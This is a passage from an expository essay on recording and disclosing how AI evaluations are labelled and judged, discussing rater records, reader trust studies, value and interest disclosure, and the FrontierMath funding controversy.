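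For the chatbot, the record would add roughly four hours to the nurses' 17. This assumes that each nurse spends another 30 seconds per answer noting a reason, which adds 100 minutes, or 10%. It also assumes three minutes for each of the 46 questions on the HEDS form for an evaluation of a single quality, or a little over two hours in total. Saving the original marks, the times and the rubric versions takes very little work once the software does it automatically. With 1,000 calibration answers, the nurses' notes would still add 10%, but the form would take only about 1% as long as the rating.

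Tools can reduce the extra work by making the record a by-product of rating, as Dietz's tool does. One set of nuggets can also be used to score every system that answers the question, so the work per system falls as the number of systems grows.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money. A developer's instructions to raters can reveal which weaknesses it is trying to fix, and competitors who see a good rubric can freely copy what was expensive to write. This is why a breach at a supplier alarms its customers as well as its workers. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the Mercor attack may have exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret AI projects.

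Secrecy between companies also splits the record. According to Mercor, many of its customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. The supplier then knows who the raters are and their qualifications, while the customer holds the marks they give. This limits what a thief can get from either company, but nobody has a complete record unless the two agree to combine their parts.

Delaying publication helps here too, because an old rubric is less useful to a competitor, but it is also less useful to the hospital, which has to choose a chatbot now. An independent auditor could read the rubric immediately under a confidentiality agreement, but somebody has to pay the auditor, and if the company does, readers may doubt the auditor's independence.

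### What restricted access can't solve

Gaming, copying by competitors and public pressure on raters are mainly obstacles to publishing. They arise when information reaches people outside the team, so the company can largely avoid them by keeping a full record and showing it only to an auditor or the hospital.

The other obstacles affect recording itself. Thieves can steal a file that the company never meant to publish, and data-protection law applies from the moment the company collects the data. Writing down reasons takes the same time whether or not anyone outside reads them. Restricting access doesn't reassure a nurse who fears dismissal if the employer can still read the record. If that nurse hides a doubt, the auditor will receive a record that looks complete but omits it.

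A company that can't record everything should start with what it can't recover later: each rater's original marks, the order of events and the dated versions of the rubric. Saving these takes little effort and requires few personal details. The company can ask raters about their training or religion later if it has a good reason, can still reach them and leaves them free to decline.

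## Trust when readers learn who labelled or judged

If the health-advice company gets past these obstacles and publishes its record, some readers may trust the 68% figure more and others less. Whether either change is an improvement depends on how much trust the figure deserves.

### Warranted and perceived trust

Perceived trust is how much readers say they trust an evaluation, while warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the evaluation is. Disclosing who labelled or judged can raise one while lowering the other.

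Imagine asking hospital managers how likely it is that two new nurses, using the same rubric on the same answers, would produce a score within 5 points of the published 68%. The true chance is 50%, but the managers don't know that. In this invented example, their average guess depends on what the company tells them besides the score:

| What the company adds | Managers' average guess | Distance from the true 50% |
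|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 20 points |
| "Reviewed by nurses with 16 years' combined experience" | 85% | 35 points |
| The full record, including the scores of 60% and 72% under other adjudication rules | 55% | 5 points |

The line about experience is true, but the managers can't learn from it how two other nurses would mark the answers. It raises their perceived trust and makes that trust less warranted. The full record lowers their confidence to about the right level. Managers who started out too sceptical would have needed to become more trusting instead.

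*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has a stricter definition, under which trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A manager might trust the 68% because the company's report looks professional. If the figure happens to be sound, the manager has the right amount of trust, but would have trusted a bad figure just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

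The stricter definition is useful because it suggests an experiment. Researchers can vary the quality of an evaluation and see whether trust follows:

sensitivity to quality = average trust in good evaluations − average trust in poor ones

Disclosure helps if it increases this difference, even if average trust goes down.

### How averaging can inflate confidence

Readers who learn that an evaluation used an LLM judge, two nurses and several quality measures may trust it too much because it had so many checks. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often. They call it "trust inflation" when confidence in a combined result exceeds the reliability of its weakest part.

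In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality. The mean is 0.79, which looks respectable, although the model gets its facts wrong a lot. Gilda and Gilda recommend the lowest score as the default for safety-critical uses. They treat it as one end of a range of options:

combined score = w₁ × highest score + w₂ × second highest + … + wₙ × lowest score

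The weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last term gives the lowest score. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the model in the example would get 0.71. Gilda and Gilda don't insist on particular weights, but they want evaluators to state their choice.

Ranking models by their lowest score instead of their mean can change the results a great deal. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models both ways, using ten tests from one version of HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, and the two top fives had no model in common. But part of this difference may be due to the tests' different scales. One of the low scores they mention is 0.26 on a translation test, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. A good translation can use different words, so 0.26 there isn't necessarily worse than 0.86 on a medical exam. Ranking models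 by their lowest score could therefore largely mean ranking them by their translation score.

The factuality example also confuses the model's performance with the reliability of the measurement. A score of 0.41 means that the model did badly, but the evaluators may have measured this very reliably. Gilda and Gilda propose ceilings on the reliability of the evidence itself, with at most 0.70 for LLM judges and crowdworkers and at most 0.95 for controlled human evaluations. A result that combines them gets no more than 0.70.

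This rule fits some hybrid evaluations much better than others. If the nurses only approve verdicts the judge has already shown them, "judge plus nurses" sounds like two sources of evidence but may be little more than one, so a ceiling set by the judge is reasonable. But if the nurses score independently and the company uses their labels to correct the judge, adding the weaker source can improve the result, as it did when the judge's verdicts cut the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.9. Gilda and Gilda partly allow for this, since they accept that independent signals can strengthen each other.

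They also want each result to have an expiry date, because test questions leak into training data and systems change. The nurses' marks are evidence about the chatbot they tested, but a reader who sees "validated by nurses" a year later may be looking at a different model.

*Position* is an argument about how to combine scores and has no data on how confident readers become. The closest experiments on readers concern labels for training AI and the authorship of texts. Participants in those experiments did not judge evaluation scores.

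### When people can see the labels

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a website for a fictitious AI system that recognised emotions in photographs of faces. Participants read that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 images to train the system.

The experiment randomly varied three things. Participants either watched a video of a crowdworker labelling images, saw a labelling feature they couldn't use, or were invited to label some images themselves. They then saw a sample of the labelled data, in which either all the happy and sad faces were labelled correctly or half were labelled incorrectly. Finally, some participants saw the system classify two Black and two white faces, while the rest saw no results. The system classified all four faces correctly in the unbiased version, but misclassified both Black faces and neither white face in the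 biased version.

People who saw correct labels rated the training data about 3 points more credible on a 7-point scale. People who found the data more credible also tended to trust the system more. How far this applied to cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent and reliable, depended on the results they saw. The statistical model gave these estimates of cognitive trust, from 1 to 7:

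| Results participants saw | Data seemed less credible | Data seemed more credible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 5.62 |
| Unbiased | 4.61 | 5.75 |
| Biased | 3.53 | 3.66 |

After participants saw biased results, the credibility of the data made almost no difference to their cognitive trust. That seems sensible, since good labels are a reason to expect a good system, and the participants now had direct evidence that this system wasn't good.

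Credible data increased cognitive trust except when the system was biased. The paper's abstract applies this exception to trust in general, but among people who had seen biased results, those who found the data more credible still felt more warmly towards the system and were more willing to act on its judgements. Chen and Sundar regard this as a risk of overtrust. The risk may be mild, because average willingness to act on the system's judgements was only 3.06 out of 7 across the whole experiment. Participants had also seen only two errors, which they may have put down to chance.

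Chen and Sundar detected no difference in how credible people found the data, whether they had watched a crowdworker label images or labelled images themselves. They suspect that the contrast between perfect and half-wrong labels was so strong that it left little room for who did the labelling to matter. Most people can tell whether a face is smiling but not whether an answer about drug interactions is correct, so they may rely more heavily on who judged the answer.

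The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw no labels, so it cannot show whether seeing good labels raised trust in the system or seeing bad ones lowered it. It does show that people can respond to the quality of labels when the errors are obvious.

### When people see who the labellers were

A second experiment tested the effect of information about the labellers' backgrounds. In Chen and Sundar's *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), 597 people used a mock AI system. The researchers separately varied whether it displayed racial diversity in its training images and in the backgrounds of the people who labelled those images. According to Chen's summary, they also varied whether the system's results were racially biased and whether it invited feedback.

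Either sign of diversity led people to expect more fairness, and these expectations were associated with higher trust. Chen and Sundar attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by how closely it resembles a familiar type. A diverse group of labellers resembles the kind of group people expect to produce a fair system.

It is unclear whether these people were responding to evidence or to a reassuring cue. The labellers' diversity is some evidence, because people from different groups sometimes notice different problems, but it is much weaker than the labels themselves. A diverse group can still label faces carelessly, and developers can build a biased system from accurate labels.

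Chen and Sundar (2023) cite Chen's dissertation for the finding that expecting a system to be fair could lead to higher trust even after people had seen it perform in a biased way. The 2024 article presents that dissertation study, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*. People who were weighing evidence should also have changed their minds when they saw biased results, so the diversity information seems to have worked at least partly as a reassuring cue. The word "could" leaves open how large or consistent this effect was.

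Inviting feedback did not significantly change people's willingness to use the system when its results were biased. When the results were unbiased, the invitation made people less willing to use it, especially white participants, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful. A company that asks readers to challenge its evaluation might likewise make them doubt a sound result.

Giving readers more evidence doesn't help if they overlook the problem in it. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), a follow-up with 769 people in three experiments, showed participants training images with a racial pattern. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most participants noticed no bias in the images and became suspicious only when the system's results were biased, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black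 participants were more likely to notice the bias, mainly when the unhappy faces were Black.

In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, people easily spotted sad faces labelled as happy. They could see each wrong label from a single image, but could see the racial pattern only by comparing many images that were all correctly labelled. Records of human judgement contain both kinds of problem. A hospital manager might notice that a nurse passed one terrible answer, but miss that all the answers N1 failed concern emergency care. Publishing the nurses' marks lets readers find this pattern, but somebody still has to look for it. A short table of the answers each nurse failed, grouped by topic, would make it much easier to see.

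Both experiments by Chen and Sundar tested how readers react to facts about the labels or labellers. Readers may react differently to statements about values and interests, which the experiments did not test.

### "Human with AI" and "AI with human"

A description of a hybrid evaluation has to include how people and AI divided the work. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested how labels affect readers, but the labels showed who had written a comment, not who had judged it.

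They recruited 505 people in the United States and showed each of them 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants learned that all the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or learned nothing about the source. In reality, people had written every comment with AI assistance. Participants rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5 and, at the end, their trust in the commenter on the same scale:

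| Label | Trust in the commenter | Logic of sound comments | Logic of flawed comments | Difference in logic ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 2.93 | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| No label | 2.83 | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

The comments were equally good under every label, so the differences in trust can't be due to their quality. The last column measures sensitivity to quality using the ratings of logic. People who saw no label trusted the commenter least but were best at telling sound comments from flawed ones. With the label "human", trust was highest and sensitivity fell by more than two-thirds, mainly because people rated the flawed comments more leniently, while their ratings of the sound ones barely changed.

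Participants nevertheless disliked having no label, and 461 of the 505 ranked it last of the five options at the end. Readers may therefore ask for information that makes their judgement worse, at least when that information does not indicate quality, as in this experiment.

The word order of the label mattered more for some ratings than for others. Trust was 0.33 points higher for "human with AI assistance" than for "AI with human assistance", but chance could explain that gap (p = 0.07). The gap in ratings of flawed comments was 0.78 points and very unlikely to be due to chance. In describing how they thought the comments had been written, participants tended to take "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas checked by a person. The distinction wasn't clear to everyone, since only 67% of those who saw "AI with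 human assistance" correctly identified their label afterwards.

Participants' trust in the commenter may partly have resulted from how logical they had rated the comments. They rated the commenter only after reading all 32 comments, so those who had accepted more of the flawed arguments had more reason to trust the person making them.

If readers treat descriptions of judging in the same way, the company could influence them just by calling its work "an expert evaluation with AI support" rather than "an AI evaluation with expert support". Both phrases could describe the same work, but readers might take the first to mean that nurses made most of the judgements. Stating who did what leaves less room for misreading: "An AI judge scored 1,100 answers. Two nurses independently scored 100 of them, and a doctor settled their disagreements. Using these labels to correct the judge lowered the pass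 rate from 80% to 68%."

Putting the human first doesn't always earn the most trust, however. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or worked while an AI monitored the scan automatically. People rated the technician's expertise highest when the AI monitored the scan. They may have seen the monitoring as a routine safeguard and the request for help as a sign of uncertainty.

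Kim and colleagues also combined these data with an earlier experiment on academic advising. In both settings, people thought less of experts who made mistakes, even when an AI caught the mistake and the task succeeded. This could discourage honest record-keeping. If a file shows a doctor overruling a nurse, readers may mostly remember that the nurse was wrong, even though the correction is evidence that the checking worked.

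Disclosing AI involvement doesn't always reduce trust either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an LLM had written a research abstract, and disclosure increased their trust even when an LLM had written all of it. With the news comments, trust was about the same whether the label was "AI" or there was no label. The effect of a label seems to depend on the kind of text and on what readers would otherwise assume, so the effect size in any one of these studies is a poor guide to how readers would react to an evaluation score.

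### The missing test on evaluation scores

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether telling readers about the evaluators changes their trust in an evaluation score. The closest work on scores examines what readers want to know. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners, who repeatedly asked whether they had enough information to trust a result enough to base a decision on it. The resulting cards flag missing information and scores that may not be comparable, but don't grade the evaluation. Interviews like these can identify useful information, but they can't show whether having it makes readers' trust more accurate.

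A direct test would need a good evaluation and a poor one with the same score. In the good one, two nurses could score the answers independently. In the poor one, they could approve verdicts they had already seen, spending four seconds on each. Half the readers of each evaluation would see only the score, and the other half would also see the record. If the record helps readers judge quality, it should lower trust in the poor evaluation more than in the good one.

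Such a test needs many participants. Suppose trust ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a point. They need about 250 people to test whether disclosure changes average trust, but about 1,000 to test whether it changes sensitivity to quality by the same amount. The participants should also include people who choose AI systems for hospitals, since they may read a record more carefully than paid volunteers.

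The test should include a third group that sees only a reassuring line about experienced nurses. That line might well produce the highest average trust, in which case a company that looked only at the average would choose it over the full record.

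## Trust when evaluators disclose their values and interests

A line about experienced nurses describes only their qualifications. The company could also tell readers what its evaluators value and who pays them. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Evaluators' values and interests influence their judgements.
2. Readers who know those values and interests can allow for their influence.
3. Disclosure therefore makes readers better at judging the result.

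*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) describes how some scholars apply this reasoning to scientists. They argue that values are hard to keep out of research, so scientists who state theirs help the public see what may have influenced the findings.

Values influence some evaluations, as the three psychiatrists' marks for boundaries showed, but they have little influence when a nurse checks whether an answer includes the emergency number. Readers who know a nurse's background also can't tell from it whether it made the nurse stricter or more lenient.

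Adjusting for an evaluator's values is harder than knowing what they are. Suppose the company discloses that D1, the doctor who wrote the rubric, dislikes needless emergency referrals. Readers can guess that this lowered the score, but not by how much. If four of the 100 calibration answers failed only because of a needless referral, counting them as passes would raise the corrected score from 68% to 72%. If none did, the score wouldn't change. Readers can find out which is true if they have the marks and the reasons for them, but with only the statement about D1, they may adjust the score far too much or too little.

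The argument also assumes that evaluators can describe their own values accurately, and that disclosing them doesn't change how they judge. Both assumptions are doubtful. Most of the relevant experiments are about scientists, not people who evaluate AI.

### A scientist who states a priority

In September 2015, Elliott and colleagues showed 494 people in the United States the final slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence. The talk was about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in many plastics. Scientists dispute its health risks, and Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions, Spence also stated a value, naming either economic growth or public health as a top national priority. Participants then rated their trust in Spence from 1 to 7, on questions such as whether Spence would report all sides of the research fairly.

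Trust was 0.89 points lower when Spence prioritised economic growth, and 0.46 points lower when Spence prioritised public health, than when the slide stated no value. Spence's conclusion had a larger effect on trust than either value statement. Trust was 1.33 points higher when Spence found that BPA causes harm.

Participants had already said which of the two priorities they favoured themselves. The effect of each statement on trust varied with their answer and with Spence's conclusion (asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level):

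| Participants' own priority | Spence's conclusion | Spence states economic growth | Spence states public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | BPA is harmless | −1.01* | −0.47 |
| Economic growth | BPA is harmful | +0.10 | −0.42 |
| Public health | BPA is harmless | −1.64* | −0.19 |
| Public health | BPA is harmful | −0.67* | −0.92* |

Even participants who shared Spence's priority trusted Spence less when the conclusion suited that priority. When Spence shared their priority, people who favoured public health trusted Spence 0.92 points less for finding harm, but only 0.19 points less for finding none. Elliott and colleagues suggest that people suspect scientists of reasoning towards the conclusions they want. If so, participants were making some allowance for values, which disclosure is meant to make possible.

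The pattern comes from small groups, though, the smallest of which had 90people split across three versions of the slide. A rough calculation from the published standard errors shows that the difference between 0.92 and 0.19 could be due to chance (p is about 0.1). The more secure finding is that no group trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value.

In a second experiment, another 482 people read Spence's recommendation to regulate BPA more or less strictly. Stating a public-health priority no longer lowered trust significantly. Stating an economic one lowered it by 1.05 points, with significant drops only among participants who put public health first. People may accept values more readily in policy advice than in factual assessments.

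### Why the replication came out differently

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 people. The average rating of Spence's trustworthiness was 4.94 out of 7 with a stated value and 5.05 without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so they found no evidence that disclosing values generally reduces trust. They also found no significant increase in trust when Spence shared the reader's values.

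Spence's conclusion still strongly affected ratings, which averaged 5.47 when Spence found BPA harmful and 4.48 when Spence found it harmless. Among scientists who stated a value, those who prioritised public health scored about 0.6 points higher than those who prioritised economic growth.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they analysed the data. Elliott and colleagues split their sample into four groups and looked for significant effects in each. Hicks and Lobato analysed the whole sample together and estimated the effect of shared values while controlling for the scientist's values and the reader's own. The controls are necessary because 63% of the original participants favoured public health. A scientist who stated that priority therefore usually agreed with the reader, so a general preference for public-health scientists could be mistaken for an effect of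 shared values. When Hicks and Lobato applied their method to the original data, the shared-values effect was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

The penalty for disclosure still appeared in the original data, so the method of analysis can't explain why it disappeared in 2021. The later sample was twice as large and came from Prolific, which balanced it by age, gender and race, while the original came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. Hicks and Lobato also used a different rating scale. They suggest that the Covid pandemic had got people used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. That is plausible, but the year, recruitment site and scale all changed together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Liberals and graduates were overrepresented in both samples.

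The two studies' results differ less than their headline findings suggest. The original study also had people rate Spence on qualities such as competence and honesty, which is the closest match to the later scale. On those ratings, Spence scored 0.44 points lower after stating an economic priority than after stating a public-health one, fairly close to the later gap of 0.6. If the 0.6 holds for the whole 2021 sample, Spence scored about 4.6 after the economic statement and 5.2 after the public-health one, compared with 5.05 after neither. An average penalty near zero can therefore hide lower ratings for people who state an unpopular value.

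Neither study can show whether readers judged Spence more accurately. Participants saw no evidence about BPA, so there was no correct level of trust to compare their ratings with.

### A personal stake in the topic

In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) examined how people react to researchers who are personally affected by what they study. They ran two online studies in Germany with 621 participants in total. Each participant read a proposal by a fictional Dr. Lohr, who planned to study either how people react to queer colleagues at work or how they perceive vegans. Lohr either disclosed a personal connection to the topic (being gay or vegan) or said there was none.

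The effect depended on readers' existing attitudes to the topic. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower they rated Lohr for being personally affected, calculated from the published regression coefficients. "Favourable" means an attitude one standard deviation above the sample average, and "less favourable" means one standard deviation below it.

| Topic | Readers' attitude | Lohr's trustworthiness | Credibility of Lohr's future findings |
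|---|---|---|---|
| Queer employees | Favourable | +0.68 | +0.50 |
| Queer employees | Less favourable | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Vegans | Favourable | +0.52 | +0.36 |
| Vegans | Less favourable | −0.38 | −0.64 |

In the first study, even the "less favourable" readers were mildly positive about the topic, scoring about 3.9 on an attitude scale from 1 to 6. In the second study, such readers scored about 3.0, below the midpoint, and the negative reactions were stronger. Readers in the second study also extended their opinion of Lohr to research on veganism in general.

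These results cast some doubt on the claim that readers can adjust for an evaluator's interests. If being vegan biases Lohr's research, the bias in the findings is the same for every reader. Adjusting for it should therefore move all readers' judgements in roughly the same direction, but the same sentence about Lohr made the judgements of favourable and unfavourable readers diverge. Readers were also judging findings that didn't exist yet. A favourable reader could reasonably argue that vegans know more about how people treat vegans, but that knowledge should have impressed unfavourable readers too.

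The studies compared one disclosure with another. They had no group in which Lohr was silent about the matter, so they can't show whether Lohr would have done better to say nothing. Most participants were women, and most were students or graduates.

### Can evaluators report their own bias?

Some journals now ask researchers for a positionality statement, which describes how their background, identity or beliefs may have affected their work. *Positionality and Its Problems* gives three reasons to avoid such statements. Authors can't write credible ones, because their position also limits how well they can see it. Science reduces bias through collective checking, which doesn't depend on anyone's biography. And asking scholars about themselves weakens the norms that keep research impartial. Savolainen (2023), a sociologist, adds that many statements are really meant to signal political loyalty.

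Defenders of positionality statements accept that people sometimes misjudge themselves. According to *Positionality statements in science*, self-assessments will miss some biases and report others that aren't there, as happens with other assumptions in research, but once researchers have stated an assumption, others can scrutinise it. The essay describes statements as most useful where a result depends heavily on one person's implicit decisions. Pownall and Cordoba consider them relevant to all research, because somebody always chooses the questions, the data and the categories. They also warn that a list of identities becomes tokenistic if it doesn't explain how these affected the work.

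The dispute continues, with a further critique in *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026).

The objection about self-knowledge is strong when evaluators have to assess their own bias. Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made, and a nurse who writes "my background did not affect my marks" may be sincere but wrong. The objection is much weaker when evaluators disclose facts such as N2's employment by the company, which an outsider can check without relying on N2's self-knowledge.

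Disclosure can also make searches for bias more reliable. Suppose an outsider tests N1's marks for 20 possible patterns, such as strictness about referrals or leniency about medication. At the usual 5% threshold, the outsider should expect about one false alarm even if N1 has no bias. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If N1 has stated a strong view about needless referrals, the outsider can test that pattern first and treat anything found in the other 19 with more caution. The outsider can do this only if the company also releases the marks.

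Disclosure also works only if people are willing to share their values and interests. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* reports a survey in which 51% of researchers supported openness about their own use, but only 41% thought public openness was feasible. *Increasing disability inclusion through self-relevant research* points out that disclosure statements can also put pressure on people with invisible identities. This adds to the privacy problems of a detailed record.

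### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Financial interests are easier to verify than values, but readers still need to learn of them in time. FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics made by the research organisation Epoch AI. A program checks the final answers, so scoring requires no human judgement, but more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems.

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. The same day, Epoch AI released a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by a contractor who had worked on the test. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

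The December acknowledgement didn't mention that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, which mattered most for interpreting the score. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, confirmed the access in a reply to the post and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by scoring many experimental models and keeping whatever raises the score. Readers who knew only about the funding had no reason to consider that possibility.

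Epoch AI could have told contributors more about the funding than it did. Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source, and that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name, in which case Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying. Its director later said that it had told only those who explicitly asked. This affected contributors' consent as well as their trust, since some might have declined to write problems for an AI developer.

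The late disclosure damaged trust in both organisations. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of deliberately making its model look closer to human-level intelligence than it was. Altenmüller and colleagues warn that an undisclosed interest may be especially harmful when someone else reveals it, though they didn't test this.

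Epoch AI apologised and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. The director promised that Epoch AI would own its future tests, offer AI companies equal access and tell all contributors about the funding. It appears to have kept the promise about ownership. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner of a newer set of unsolved problems and sells anyone access to the programs that check solutions. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

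None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that Epoch AI couldn't reproduce the o3 score, but different settings or a different version of the model could explain that. By the summer of 2026, newer models had surpassed that score, with Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 90% and OpenAI's newest models slightly higher, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Anthropic's result suggests that a developer can do very well without the access OpenAI had.

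The test had flaws besides its funding. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even complete disclosure of OpenAI's role in 2024 would not have revealed these errors to readers.

### When disclosure changes the judgement itself

Elliott and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted research less after learning that industry had funded it. These people could have been sensibly allowing for bias. But if disclosure makes the evaluator more biased, readers can allow for bias and still end up worse off than without disclosure.

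Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported the best-known example of this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from people who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they suggested even higher values. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but too little, and their guesses became less accurate.

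There are at least two possible reasons. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, or they may exaggerate because they expect that person to discount their advice. Either could affect an evaluation. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are good enough by the rubric, and raters with a stake in the company pass 66%. If they know that readers will be told about their stake, they pass 72%. Readers who then subtract 4 points arrive at 68%, which is 8 points too high, compared with 6 without the disclosure.

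Nurses may behave differently from people in a guessing game, because they have professional duties and their marks are open to checking. An adviser also speaks to one person and can imagine how that person will react, while a nurse's marks are averaged with others. Still, the result is a reason to remove an interest where possible before relying on disclosure. The health-advice company could replace N2 with a nurse who doesn't work for it, or at least make sure the pass rate doesn't affect either nurse's pay or job.

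### What probably applies to raters of AI

Readers will probably be suspicious when a result suits the evaluator's interests. The hospital is likely to discount N2's marks if N2, the company's employee, passes more of the company's chatbot's answers than N1 does, but may find N2 unusually convincing if N2 passes fewer. The evidence from the BPA experiments is weak, but this second reaction is easy to justify, since an employee has little reason to be unfair to the company's product.

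Readers' own attitudes are likely to matter when the chatbot's answers touch on disputed values. Disclosing that a rater is religious or vegan could divide readers of an evaluation about abortion or diet, much as Lohr's disclosure did, but would probably make little difference to readers of one about rashes. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest teams that mix people who have a personal stake with people who don't. A panel of raters can do this easily, though the researchers didn't test whether it reassures readers.

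The distinction between facts and policy may also apply here. Choosing a pass mark is like recommending a policy, so readers may accept that M1's values influenced it. They may object more if a nurse's values seem to influence whether a statement about a drug interaction is marked correct.

The size of these effects is much less likely to carry over. The same slide about BPA produced a clear average penalty in 2015 and almost none in 2021. Both studies also asked members of the public about a single scientist with one conclusion, whereas a hospital manager would read about several evaluators whose judgements are combined into one score, and might have money and patients' safety at stake.

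### An experiment on raters and readers

A direct test would have to measure how disclosure affects both evaluators and the people who read their results. It could start by randomly assigning nurses to three groups that score the same answers. The first group would receive a flat fee. The second would also receive a bonus for every answer they pass, but readers would not be told. The third would receive the same fee and bonus, and would know that readers will be told about the bonus.

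The gap between the first two groups would show how much the bonus biases the marks. If the third group passed more answers than the second, disclosure would have made the bias worse. If individual nurses' pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the researchers would need about 100 nurses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

For the readers' half, the researchers could choose two small panels that each included a nurse with a bonus and that both arrived at 68%. In one, the bonus made almost no difference, and a large independent panel would have given 67%. In the other it inflated the marks, and the independent panel would have given 58%. Readers would see one of the two evaluations and estimate the independent panel's score. The results might look like this:

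| What readers learn | Average estimate, sound evaluation (true figure 67%) | Average estimate, inflated evaluation (true figure 58%) | Average distance from the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 66% | 66% | 4.5 points |
| Score and the bonus | 60% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| Score, the bonus and each nurse's marks | 66% | 59% | 1 point |

In this invented outcome, disclosing the bonus makes readers more sceptical but no more accurate, because they discount the sound evaluation as heavily as the inflated one. Asking readers for an estimate lets researchers compare each answer with a correct value, which the studies of Spence and Lohr lacked.

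The researchers should repeat the test with a disclosed value, such as a nurse's view on abortion, in place of the bonus, and ask readers beforehand for their own views on the issue. Hicks and Lobato note that ratings of trustworthiness may not match what people do, and suggest asking people whether they accept a claim or support a policy. The researchers should therefore also include a purchasing decision, for example by asking hospital managers whether they would offer the chatbot to patients.
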